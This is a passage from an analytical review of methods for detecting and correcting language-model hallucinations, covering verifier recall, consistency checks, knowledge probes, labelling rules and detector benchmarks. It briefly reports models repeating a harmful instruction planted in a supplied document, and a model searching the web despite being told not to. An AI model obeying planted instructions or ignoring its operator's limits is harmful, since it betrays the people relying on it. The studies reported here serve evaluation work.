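miss rate = (289 ÷ 300) × (2 ÷ 89) + (11 ÷ 300) × (3 ÷ 11) = 3.2%

The checker can miss errors in only 3.2% of the claims it accepts and still have a recall of around 40%, because most of the claims were correct to begin with. It accepted 14,274 claims, of which about 452 (3.2%) were wrong. We can compare these missed errors with the audited alarms, counting only true hallucinations as wrong.

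| | Wrong | Not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 284 | 322 | 606 |
| Accepted | about 452 | about 13,822 | 14,274 |
| Total | about 736 | about 14,144 | 14,880 |

The checker flagged 284 of the 736 wrong claims, a recall of about 39%. If it had accepted every claim, the miss rate would have been 736 ÷ 14,880, or 4.9%. The check lowered that to 3.2%.

By Bayes' rule, a flag divides the odds that a claim is correct by about 17, while an acceptance multiplies them by only 1.6. A flagged claim was still slightly more likely to be correct than incorrect, because about 95% of the claims were correct.

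The estimate of 452 is rough. The 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 0.7% to 6.7%, so recall could be between 23% and 75%. The counts also include the same claim several times, because all four settings checked the same answers. The internist saw only claims that the verifier had marked as supported. Undecided claims also pass through the system, and nobody estimated how many of those were wrong.

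The published recall of 35.6% to 41.2% for one run is calculated differently. It is based on distinct errors, and only those that the checker flagged at least once in some setting or run. The total leaves out errors that the checker never flagged, so the published recall is probably too high.

Combining three runs raised recall to between 71% and 80%, and Masimov and colleagues recommend this because a run costs less than two cents per question. However, each run seems to have started with a newly written answer, so an error found in one run may have been absent from the other two answers rather than missed by their checks. Checking the same answer three times would probably raise recall by less.

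### What automatic correction did

After the first pass, GPT-5.4 rewrote the answers to fix the flagged claims, and the verifier checked them again, for up to three rounds. By the end, the verifier flagged nothing in 96% to 99% of the answers. Of the 59 distinct hallucinations, 38 were properly corrected and eight became weaker, more defensible statements.

The verifier still flagged 76 claims in the final answers. The audit found that 49 of these were errors, in 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%). Correction had introduced 17 of the 49 errors (35%).

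Much of the damage came from the verifier rejecting correct claims. The rewriting model is then instructed to fix a claim that was already right, and it may introduce an error. This happened to 15 of the 75 distinct claims that the verifier had wrongly rejected. The model weakened others until the verifier accepted them.

The paper describes the overall result as a reduction of "roughly an order of magnitude", from 284 hallucinations to 32 answers with errors. This compares a count of claims with a count of answers. Counted in claims, the errors fell from 284 to 49, a factor of about six.

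More importantly, the 1.7% includes only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. It leaves out the wrong claims the verifier had accepted, an estimated 452 on the first pass. If each of those was in a different answer and survived the rewriting, nearly a quarter of the final answers would contain one. Some answers probably had several, but the real share of answers with an error could still be far above 1.7%.

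Correction was less risky in the oncology study. It improved 50% of the answers about tumour board cases and made 7.5% worse. On the test set, it improved 10% and made none worse. Those answers drew on the guidelines from the start, and the alarms were more precise. A user who doesn't know how precise a verifier's alarms are would do better to leave the answer unchanged and show the flag to a person.

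### Documents compared with the model's own signals

*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared document-based checks with methods that use only the model. Researchers had mostly tested the two on different data, because a fixed collection of claims doesn't include the token probabilities or repeated answers that model-only methods need. The team therefore had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B write new answers to six sets of general-knowledge questions and ran both kinds of check on them.

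A larger Qwen model labelled the answers using reference answers and source passages. Four students reviewed 1,602 of its labels and agreed with 97.4% of the "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of the others.

Thirteen methods used signals such as token probabilities, repeated answers or the model's internal activity. Four others searched Wikipedia by keyword, took the top three passages and judged the answer against them. Two of these used a language model as the verifier, and the other two used BERT, a much smaller model that the team trained on labelled answers. The table gives the best AUROC for each kind of method.

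| Answering model and questions | Best model-only method | Best document method | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, linked facts | 0.699 | 0.649 | 0.727 |
| Llama, comparisons (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.765 | 0.781 | 0.818 |
| Llama, comparisons (HotpotQA) | 0.754 | 0.741 | 0.799 |
| Llama, Google users' questions | 0.763 | 0.754 | 0.822 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.804 | 0.826 | 0.855 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.767 | 0.736 | 0.825 |
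| Qwen, linked facts | 0.721 | 0.590 | 0.724 |
| Qwen, comparisons (2WikiMultihopQA) | 0.745 | 0.640 | 0.729 |
| Qwen, comparisons (HotpotQA) | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.823 |
| Qwen, Google users' questions | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.803 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.813 | 0.762 | 0.810 |
| Qwen, TriviaQA | 0.745 | 0.812 | 0.860 |

Model-only methods won four of the six comparisons with Llama and three of the six with Qwen. This count slightly favors them because they had thirteen chances to produce the best score, compared with four for the document methods. A user also has to pick one method in advance, and the best single model-only method scored nearly the same as the best document method when averaged over all twelve tests (0.688 and 0.690).

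The two kinds of check often failed on different answers. When a method misjudged an answer, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another method of the same kind.

The best combination first uses a language model to compare the answer with the retrieved passages and classify it as supported, contradicted or undecided. The program uses either of the first two verdicts as it stands. If the verdict is undecided, it uses length-normalised entropy instead, which needs only token probabilities. This combination averaged 0.758, compared with 0.688 for the entropy alone and 0.651 for the corresponding document check alone.

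Combinations did best in ten of the twelve rows, so the paper's statement that they "consistently" do best is slightly too strong. Its case studies support the idea behind the fallback. In one, the verifier labeled the correct answer a hallucination when the search found nothing about the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in a film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*, but accepted it when given the right passage.

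These results probably understate how useful documents can be, because the search was basic and both answering models are small and now old. But the test used general-knowledge questions, which suit Wikipedia well. The answer to an engineer's question might be in a standard that the search program can't open.

### Checks for ordinary software

Some parts of a document check don't need a language model. A program can test whether a quotation occurs in the cited text, whether a publication date falls within a given period, or whether a DOI, the permanent identifier of a published article, links to a page. It returns the same result each time and takes very little computation. When it makes a mistake, someone can find and change the rule responsible, which is much harder with a model's judgement.

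Of the 59 distinct hallucinations in the cardiology answers, 25 were wrong numbers. One accepted claim gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute, but the guideline's threshold is 170. Masimov and colleagues think that a program comparing numbers and the wording of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors that the internist found, though it would still need the right passage to compare against.

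Looking up a citation's identifier isn't enough to verify the citation, because, as *CiteCheck* (2026) points out, a real identifier can appear with an unrelated title or list of authors. Its system therefore first finds the closest real publication and then has a model compare the details.

A genuine reference can fail a look-up. A publisher's website may block automated requests, and *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a tool that treats a DOI as missing only if the DOI registry rejects it. The tool also gives titles and authors a similarity score, and many of its false alarms were genuine references that scored below the threshold. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) puts doubtful references in an "unresolved" group, which contains both real papers with incomplete records and invented ones that partly resemble real papers. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*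 (2026) advises sending failed references to a person instead of rejecting them automatically.

Numbers are harder to check because the same value can appear in a document for an unrelated reason. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers in which AI agents reported their own experiments. They labelled 211 reported results by hand and traced 158 to the right place in the agents' files. Another 47 came from the wrong experiment, measure or run, and only six were nowhere in the files. A simple search for the number accepted 87% to 95% of the results that lacked proper support.

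The stricter program also uses fixed rules. It compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels beside it in the file. For example, it matched an entropy of 0.8749 in one paper to an entry of 0.87487 labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It then repeats the search with ten slightly different values and certifies the result only if the real value matches better than all of them. In another paper, the value 0.1000 occurred 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting, so the program didn't certify the result.

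Of the 85 results that the strict program certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. But on papers set aside for testing, it certified only about a third of the traceable results. Of the 31 results it left uncertified there, 19 were traceable, so a user who treated "not certified" as "false" would have been wrong about most of them.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the three best matches for each number. It accepted 95% of the traceable results, but also 19 of the 53 untraceable ones. The strict program accepted seven of those 53.

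The program and Claude work well together because they seem to make mistakes independently. In a subset of 129 results that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, 35 were untraceable. The program accepted six of these and Claude accepted 11. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both have accepted about two of the 35, and they both accepted one. Of the 52 results that both accepted, 51 were traceable.

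## Testing whether a model knows the subject before trusting its answer

A model's repeated answers can agree because it knows the subject or because it makes the same mistake every time. Asking it a few easy questions about the subject first takes little compute and might distinguish these cases. If it can't answer them, agreement between its answers to a harder question should be treated as weak evidence that those answers are correct.

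An engineering leader who has developed critical systems for human spaceflight, writing as Jadair, tried a two-step procedure for this in a 2026 forum post, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*. The idea comes from aerospace, where engineers call a model of a physical system "anchored" when it matches real-world tests and they understand its limits. An earlier post, *A Risk-Informed Framework for AI Use in Critical Applications*, proposed applying the same standard to language models.

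1. Turn web search off and ask the model simple questions on the subject whose answers are easy to check. If it declines to answer, don't use it for this subject.
2. If it answers, turn web search on and ask the real question five times, each time in a new conversation. The less the answers vary, the more accurate they should be.

### Eight sports leagues

The real question was how many hours of play a sports league's season ending in 2023 contained, including playoffs but not overtime. No website lists this figure, so the model had to find the number of games and multiply it by the length of each. Jadair worked out the true values by hand for eight leagues, from the National Football League (NFL) to the Finnish Women's Basketball League, and dropped two others because their figures were too hard to verify. The easy question was what the winning team scored in a league's final game, for each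 of five seasons.

Four models answered: Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok 4.2 Fast. With eight leagues, four models, two runs and five answers each time, there were 320 answers to the real question and 320 to the easy one, or 640 in all. The 320 real answers form 64 sets of five. Jadair scored each set with two measures:

accuracy = 1 − |answer − true value| ÷ true value, averaged over the five answers

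stability = 1 − standard deviation of the five answers ÷ their mean

The table shows how closely each predictor followed average accuracy. An R² of 1 means the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 means a line explains none of the variation in accuracy.

| Predictor of average accuracy | Sets of answers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 64 | 0.02 |
| Stability | 64 | 0.94 |
| Stability, without sets where the model declined the easy question | 52 | 0.995 |

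Jadair developed the procedure on half of the data and tested it on the other half. After filtering, the line fitted to the first half predicted average accuracy in the second half to within 3.6 percentage points, and to within 0.3 points on average. The second half added Grok but reused the same leagues and questions, so it wasn't a test on new subjects.

Jadair, who isn't an AI researcher, describes the work as "hypothesis-generating, not hypothesis-confirming" and acknowledges several limits. The two measures are simplified and apply only to numerical answers, and one outlier among five answers can change the standard deviation greatly. Three of the four models were lighter free versions. Grok also searched the web on three of the easy questions despite instructions not to.

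### A correlation built into the measures

Much of the correlation between stability and accuracy follows from how the post defines them. Suppose four of the five answers are exactly right and the fifth is too low by a fraction e. The average accuracy is then 1 − 0.2e. Relative to the true value, four answers lie 0.2e above the mean and one lies 0.8e below it, so the standard deviation is

√((4 × 0.04e² + 0.64e²) ÷ 4) = √(0.2e²) ≈ 0.45e

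The loss of accuracy and the standard deviation are both proportional to e, so a larger error lowers both scores. If the fifth answer is 30% too low, e is 0.3, the average accuracy is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.134. Dividing the standard deviation by the average accuracy gives 0.143, so the stability is 1 − 0.143 = 0.857.

| Error in the fifth answer | Average accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
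| 0% | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.954 |
| 30% | 0.94 | 0.857 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.752 |

A straight line fits these four invented points, none of which came from a language model, with an R² of 0.999. A thermometer that gave four correct readings and one wrong one would produce the same line. The two measures also move together when answers scatter evenly around the true value, because the typical error is then about as large as the spread.

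The real data included two such sets. ChatGPT-5-mini and Grok each got one of five NFL answers wrong, giving the length of the games including breaks instead of the playing time. If that answer was three times the true value, the set's average accuracy was 0.60 and its stability 0.36. These two sets scored far below all the others, and a few extreme points can raise R² considerably.

Stability and accuracy differ when the answers share an error. Five identical answers that are all 30% too low have a stability of 1 and an accuracy of 0.70. A high R² among sets with mostly correct answers doesn't show that a user could detect such cases from stability.

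Stated confidence has no such arithmetic link to accuracy, so comparing 0.02 with 0.995 puts it at an unfair disadvantage. There was also little variation in accuracy for it to track, since 93% of the individual answers were more than 90% accurate. Even so, it was a serious failure for Gemini to state 90% confidence in an answer about the Finnish league that was almost 30% wrong.

Average accuracy is also an odd thing to predict, because it measures how close the answers are to the true value, not the probability that an answer is correct. In the example with e = 0.3, the average accuracy is 0.94, but four of the five answers are right and one is badly wrong, so a user who takes the most common answer gets the right one. By the same measure, the wrong heating value of 28.0 for coke is 87% accurate. The ten repeated coke answers from the first section would have a stability of 0.94 and an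 average accuracy of 0.92, although six of them were the same wrong figure.

Many technical answers aren't numbers. For those, Jadair suggests using semantic entropy instead of the standard deviation, but the sports study provides no evidence on how well that would work.

### What the filter removes

Filtering on the easy question targets errors that repetition can't detect. Before filtering, the five sets farthest from the line all came from the Finnish league and the Swedish Hockey League. In four of them, the answers were more consistent than accurate. In one case, ChatGPT-5-mini didn't look up the number of games in the Finnish season and repeatedly guessed too high. It had also declined to answer the easy question, so the filter removed the set.

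*PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of invented concepts, reports that researchers have repeatedly found models more likely to fabricate information about concepts that are rare in their training data, which is a good reason to expect this pattern. But the filter removed 12 sets to deal with these outliers, so at least seven of the 12 weren't among the five farthest from the line.

The filter also depends on how readily the model declines to answer. Gemini answered the easy question for every season within its training period, even for leagues it consistently got wrong, so the filter couldn't warn users about those errors. For seasons after the training period, Gemini still answered 69% of the time, compared with 31% for Grok, 13% for Opus and 0% for ChatGPT-5-mini. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and standard tests encourage guessing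 because they penalise uncertain replies. The hallucination rates in the first section suggest that many leading models still guess often.

Jadair kept sets in which the model answered the easy question wrongly, because removing them wasn't necessary to get a high R². Three runs produced answers about the Finnish league's finals, all of them wrong. A user who can check the answers to the easy questions should require them to be correct, because a wrong answer is at least as worrying as a refusal. The filter would also reject a model that has never seen the league's results but might find them, because the easy question tests memory while the real question allows a search.

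Five repeats can also miss an occasional mistake. If a model gets a question wrong one time in five, five independent answers will all be right 33% of the time. The user has to turn off the model's memory of earlier conversations. Jadair left it on at first, and the answers became artificially consistent.

The stable wrong answers give some support to asking easy questions first, but they are only a handful of cases about sport. An engineer can't assume the same filter works for material properties or design codes.

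### Using many questions from the same subject

*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) replaces the single pass-or-fail filter with a set of questions for which the model's answers have already been graded. For each new question, a program finds the k graded questions closest in meaning and records how similar each one is and whether the model got it right. These 2k values, plus the mean and standard deviation of each type, make 2k + 4 numbers, or 24 for ten neighbours. A classifier combines them with existing scores, such as verbalised confidence, to estimate the probability that the new answer is correct.

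This consistently beat using the existing scores alone, although the best type of classifier varied by task. If the model had got only four of the ten most similar fuel questions right, the estimate for the coke answer would presumably fall. But the neighbour scores depend only on the question, so they would be the same for the answers 28.0 and 24.8.

Knowledge of related facts may also show how firmly a model holds a correct answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 questions that the open model Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell to 33.8%. They then built a score from questions about neighbouring facts:

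score = share of correct answers to the main question × geometric mean of the shares for its neighbours

If the model always gets the main question right and gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time, the score is 1 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6.

Xu and colleagues tested four open models by showing them other agents' misleading replies. Accuracy fell by 11 to 19 points on the 35% of questions with the highest scores, and by 23 to 29 points on the 35% with the lowest. The models had initially answered all of these questions correctly, so the experiment didn't test whether the score can identify wrong answers.

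### Knowing the facts but missing the answer

A model can know every fact a question requires and still fail to combine them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the *compositionality gap* as the share of cases in which a model gets both steps right separately but the combined question wrong. Researchers first documented the gap in GPT-3, and *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports such failures at rates of up to 18%.

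Hu, Tong and colleagues published a larger test of this problem, Scientist QA, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026). They collected Wikipedia-based profiles of 9,090 scientists and selected the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fitted both people and added one fact that ruled one of them out. After filtering, 2,925 questions remained.

One description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, a theoretical physicist, except that the person described never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the correct answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the models also answered two *probes*: whether Einstein received the prize, and whether Witten did. They had no web access.

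| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong answers | Both probes right | Wrong answers when both probes were right | Wrong answers otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% | 28.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 27.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% | 19.1% |
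| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% | 37.2% |

When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. The models could evidently compare the candidates when given the facts.

Some of the errors with both probes right may reflect missing knowledge, because each model answered the yes/no probes only once and could have guessed correctly. *Composition Collapse* (2026) addresses this problem by first checking that a model gives the same fact consistently across paraphrases. GPT-5.2 on its high setting got exactly one probe right for 362 questions, and it answered 133 of those questions wrong. If it guessed at random on every missed probe, about as many other questions would have had two correct probes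 by luck. That could account for about 133 of its 159 errors with both probes right. For Gemini on its high setting, luck would account for only 18 of 74 such errors by the same calculation, so it is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

Hu and colleagues also wrote 500 everyday questions in which the prompt states everything the model needs. In one, maintenance staff want to read a mower's serial plate and try a key in its fuel cap, and the model has to decide whether to drive the mower there or walk without it. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek Chat.

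Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to a common association from training overriding the deciding detail. In their mathematical model, the odds of the tempting answer depend on how much more common its association is than the one the question requires. The proof assumes that the prompt doesn't shift the balance between the two candidates, which is a large part of what needs explaining. They didn't measure how often the associations occur in training data, but they ruled out a simple preference for famous people, since every language model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

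### Comparing the facts with the answer

Subject knowledge was only modest evidence of correctness in Scientist QA, even though the probes tested the deciding fact itself. GPT-5.2 on its high setting answered both probes correctly for 91% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong. Two correct probe answers have a likelihood ratio of 1.7 and raise the chance that the main answer is correct from 90% to 94%. At least one wrong probe answer lowers it to 63%. A league's final score is less closely related to total playing time, so an easy question about it would probably be weaker evidence.

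The probes are much more useful if a program compares them with the answer. If the model chooses Einstein but separately answers that he won the Nobel Prize and Witten didn't, its replies contradict its choice. Hu and colleagues suggest such a check but didn't test it, though their published counts show how it would have performed for GPT-5.2 on its high setting.

| Replies to the two probes | Questions | Answers that were correct |
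|---|---|---|
| Support the answer | 2,395 | 99.7% |
| Don't settle the question | 362 | 63% |
| Contradict the answer | 168 | 5% |

Treated as a three-level score, this comparison has an AUROC of about 0.96, while checking only whether both probes were right has an AUROC of 0.69. The comparison needs suitable probes but not their correct answers. Such probes are easy to write for Scientist QA because each question has two candidates and an explicit deciding fact. In the coke example, someone would still have to think of asking about ash.

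Standard detectors did much worse. Hu and colleagues tested them on answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and the table gives the AUROC for some of them.

| Detector | What it uses | All questions | Questions with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.528 | 0.518 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.580 | 0.593 |
| SAPLMA | Internal activity | 0.657 | 0.671 |
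| MiniCheck, one-sided | Scientists' profiles | 0.809 | 0.717 |
| MiniCheck, contrastive | Scientists' profiles | 0.987 | 0.926 |

The detectors based on repeated answers were barely better than guessing, partly because the model was often confident when it was wrong. MiniCheck, a program that checks claims against documents, worked very well in its contrastive version. But it received the complete profiles that the researchers had used to build the questions, so the search for evidence couldn't fail.

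Stated confidence gave mixed results for the larger models. On its low setting, Gemini's stated confidence averaged 97% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones. DeepSeek Chat's averaged 85% for both.

### Near misses in an energy company's rules

General knowledge of a subject is even less reassuring when the answer depends on a company's own rules. Garigliotti, Johansen and colleagues studied this in *Shall be machined*, using internal documents from the energy company Equinor. Under one rule, surfaces in contact with hydraulic oil "shall be machined". Without the document, GPT-4.1-nano advised keeping the surfaces clean and inspecting them regularly. This omits the machining requirement, but it is sensible advice, and a model that gives it would probably pass an easy test on hydraulics.

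Two data scientists at the company prepared 60 cases, each with a question, one or more relevant passages, a strictly correct answer and a near miss that a reader might accept. The near miss may turn an obligation into a recommendation or the reverse, or it may leave out part of a list or a condition. The company defines "shall" as mandatory and "should" as only a recommendation, so changing one word can make an answer wrong.

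Most of the tests used two small models, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano. Both readily adopted whatever was in the supplied passage. In one deliberately harmful test, the passage contained an instruction for engineers to destroy a device they had just repaired, along with their tools, and both models repeated the instruction as an answer.

The wording of the question also influenced the models' answers. One passage requires engineers to sign a protocol after repairing a leak. When the question was what they "should" do, GPT-5-nano answered that they "should" sign it in six of eight prompt versions, including some with the company's definitions and an instruction to prefer the passage or the stricter action. It answered "must" only when the prompt combined several instructions, including a statement that "shall" is stricter than "should". Garigliotti and colleagues give examples of this tendency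 but don't report how many of the 60 cases it affected.

They also asked each model, in separate prompts, how confident it was from 0 to 100 in the correct answer and in the near miss. The table gives the average confidence in the correct answer minus the average confidence in the near miss.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Question and definitions | 4.4 | 6.1 |
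| Question and passage | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Question, passage and definitions | 2.5 | −0.9 |

The largest gap in confidence between right and wrong answers is about six points, and in one case GPT-5-nano was slightly more confident in the near misses. The "differences of 3.25% to 4.45%" reported in the abstract are the improvements from adding definitions when there was no passage, not the gaps in confidence. Those gaps were smaller when the prompt included the passage, even though it should have made the correct answer easier to recognise. Without the passage, the models had no access to the rule, so their slight preference for the right answers may have come from the wording.

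The confidence prompt probably reduced the gaps, because it told the model to assume the proposed answer was correct before rating it. The near misses were also unusually subtle, and the models were small. Garigliotti and colleagues propose that an expert use such gaps to choose a confidence threshold for new answers. They don't report the AUROC or how widely confidence varied between cases, so there is no evidence yet that any threshold would separate correct answers from near misses.

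## Reference labels, test sets and thresholds

Testing whether a confidence threshold separates right answers from wrong ones requires first labeling each answer in the test set as right or wrong. In most of the experiments described so far, a program or another language model did this by comparing each answer with a short reference answer. Mistakes in these labels affect every score calculated from them.

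### Two rules for calling an answer wrong

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two labeling rules that researchers often call by the same name. *Reference faithfulness* counts an answer as a hallucination if it contains any claim the reference doesn't support. *Factual correctness* counts it as one only if a claim contradicts the reference or a specific detail is false.

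One of their questions is which city the River Yarra flows through, and the reference is "Melbourne". A model answered Melbourne and added that it is the capital of Victoria. That is true, so the answer passes the second rule, but it fails the first because the reference doesn't mention Victoria. If the model had added a false founding date instead, the answer would fail both.

The researchers asked three small open models 300 general-knowledge questions and collected 900 answers. One person labelled all the answers for factual correctness, looking things up where the reference wasn't enough. A second person labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90.3%. Of the 900 answers, 401 were hallucinations according to the first person's labels.

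The team then tried several automatic ways to produce the labels. ROUGE-L measures how many words an answer shares with the reference in the same order. An entailment model tests whether the reference implies the answer. The team also used seven language models as judges, each with a prompt for either rule. The table shows totals of the published counts for some of these methods.

| Source of labels | Correct answers labelled as hallucinations (of 499) | Hallucinations labelled as correct (of 401) | Disagreement with the human |
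|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness | 381 | 4 | 42.8% |
| GPT-5.4, correctness | 76 | 47 | 13.7% |
| GPT-5-mini, faithfulness | 255 | 15 | 30.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, correctness | 58 | 66 | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, faithfulness | 84 | 43 | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, correctness | 54 | 58 | 12.4% |
| ROUGE-L | 63 | 195 | 28.7% |
| Entailment model | 468 | 6 | 52.7% |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected far fewer with the same prompt, so a stronger judge isn't necessarily more literal or more lenient. The added detail in the answers explains much of the wrongful rejection. Cutting 138 correct answers down to their core reduced the share that GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected from 52.9% to 23.2%.

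A short instruction fixed most of the problem. Telling GPT-5-mini that true information missing from the reference isn't a hallucination worked nearly as well as using a prompt with a full decision tree.

Many earlier papers on detectors used ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.5. In this study, the cut-offs that best matched the human labels were between 0.03 and 0.07, because the models answered in whole sentences, while the reference answers were a few words long. A cut-off of 0.3 would have marked many more correct answers as wrong.

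Even the better labels are less reliable for long answers. With the correctness prompt, the three best judges disagreed with the human on 4% to 5% of answers up to 32 tokens long, but on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Answers to technical questions are usually more like these longer answers.

### What wrong labels do to a detector's score

Valjakka and colleagues compared labels and didn't run any detectors, but we can work out roughly what such labels would do to one. Let a be the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct, and b the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong. If the labelling mistakes have nothing to do with the detector's scores,

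measured AUROC = 0.5 + (true AUROC − 0.5) × (a + b − 1)

For GPT-5.4 with the faithfulness prompt, a is 0.97 and b is 0.51, so a detector whose true AUROC is 0.80 would appear to have an AUROC of 0.64. With the correctness prompt, a is 0.90 and b is 0.82, and the same detector would appear to have an AUROC of 0.72.

However, the labeling mistakes are probably correlated with the detector's scores, which can make the detector look better or worse than it is. For example, faithfulness labels tend to mark long answers as unfaithful. A detector that gave long answers lower estimates would do well against these labels even if it detected no false statements.

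The correctness labels count "I am not sure" as not hallucinated, because it asserts nothing false. That is reasonable for measuring hallucination, but an engineer wouldn't call this reply a correct answer. A detector that gave it a low correctness estimate would lose points.

### The case for involving experts

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025), in *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, argue that subject experts should help build a test from the start. Their evidence is a small case study with 64 questions about voting procedures and medical diagnosis. A political consultant and a physician supplied the reference answers, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the same questions, and a program scored both sets of answers on 12 measures.

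The physician's answers scored as considerably more hallucinated than the model's. One measure counts factual claims, and the physician made about three times as many (14.9 against 5.0). Another counts references to evidence, and the physician gave none, though he said he would cite "med school" if he had to name a source.

This is good evidence that those particular measures are useless for medicine. It is weaker evidence for the general argument, because several of the measures check for things like disclaimers that a text is fiction, which few current detectors do. The paper's definition of hallucination has the same fault as the measures, because it counts a statement as unverified if it cites no source.

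The consultant helped write the political questions, but the researchers wrote the medical questions from public material and asked the physician only for diagnoses. Nobody had agreed beforehand what a well-supported medical answer should look like.

Expert time can cost several hundred dollars an hour. Norman and colleagues reply that this is small compared with the cost of training a model, and that different teams can reuse the same questions for years. Reuse works for facts like the boiling point of a solvent, but less well for clinical guidelines or telecommunications standards, where someone has to keep the answer key up to date. Experts working alone also make mistakes, so a test needs at least two experts to review the doubtful cases.

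### Whether any kind of detector wins everywhere

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It covers 17 datasets. Eight are on question answering, and the rest are on summaries, answers from retrieved documents, mathematics, science theorems, computer code, calls to software tools and multilingual reading. It tests 16 detectors on answers from four open models, with some further tests on Llama 3.3 70B.

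The detectors fall into families according to what a user needs access to. Text-only methods include verbalised confidence and SelfCheckGPT. Probability methods include P(True) and semantic entropy. Internal-state methods, such as SAPLMA and MIND, read the model's internal activity and so need its weights. The table gives the average AUROC of each family over all 17 datasets. Two of the figures for Llama 3.1 8B come from combining the published results by type of task.

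| Answering model | Text only | Probabilities | Internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.661 | 0.665 | 0.659 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.676 | 0.678 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.606 | 0.646 | 0.650 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.618 | 0.652 | 0.658 |

The paper groups the datasets into eight types of task, which gives 32 combinations of task type and model. Internal-state methods had the highest family average in 16 of these, probability methods in 12 and text-only methods in four.

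Scores vary widely within a family, which the averages don't show. With Llama 3.2 3B, the internal-state methods MIND and CCS scored 0.755 and 0.567. An internal-state method was the best single detector in 25 of the 32 combinations, and in 24 of those it had trained on marked answers from the same dataset. Text-only and probability methods had no such training, so the advantage may come as much from the marked answers as from the internal activity. The experiment also doesn't show how these detectors would do on a subject they hadn't trained on.

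The doubts raised above also apply to these labels. GPT-4o-mini produced all of them by comparing answers with references, even for code, where running the program would have been a better test. Its instructions don't make clear how it should treat true information that the references lack.

A second problem with the scores is that Li and colleagues used the test answers to choose whether high or low scores from each detector count as suspicious. None of the published AUROCs is below 0.5. In Voss's tests on tables, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.423 with Gemini, which Li and colleagues would presumably have reported as 0.577. The effect is largest on small test sets. One of the code datasets had only 33 test answers, and a detector that guessed at random would score almost 0.6 there on average under this procedure.

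The running times are easier to interpret. For 100 questions with Llama 3.2 3B, scoring the probabilities of the answer the model had already written took 4.5 seconds, while most methods that needed five extra answers took over 430 seconds.

### What the test questions leave out

Multiple-choice questions are popular because a program can mark them without error, and the medical and telecommunications results in earlier sections rely heavily on them. However, the multiple-choice format removes much of what makes technical answers hard to check.

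On a multiple-choice question, a model can pick the right option by luck, even if its explanation is entirely false. Its repeated answers are also easy to compare, because only the letters have to match. In free text, a program has to decide whether two answers agree, and the BNY study suggests that this step can miss the differences in dates and amounts that matter most.

A correct answer can also be marked wrong because its units differ from the reference's. The reference for the coke question is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. An answer of 28.8 gigajoules per tonne is the same quantity, but a program that compared only the numbers would reject it. The number 28.8 is also closer to the wrong answer of 28.0 than to the reference of 24.8.

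A multiple-choice test also has one fixed answer key, whereas the right answer to a question about a guideline may depend on the edition, as with the version mismatches in the cardiology audit. A good test would name the edition in its questions and include a marking rule for cases where the user doesn't name one.

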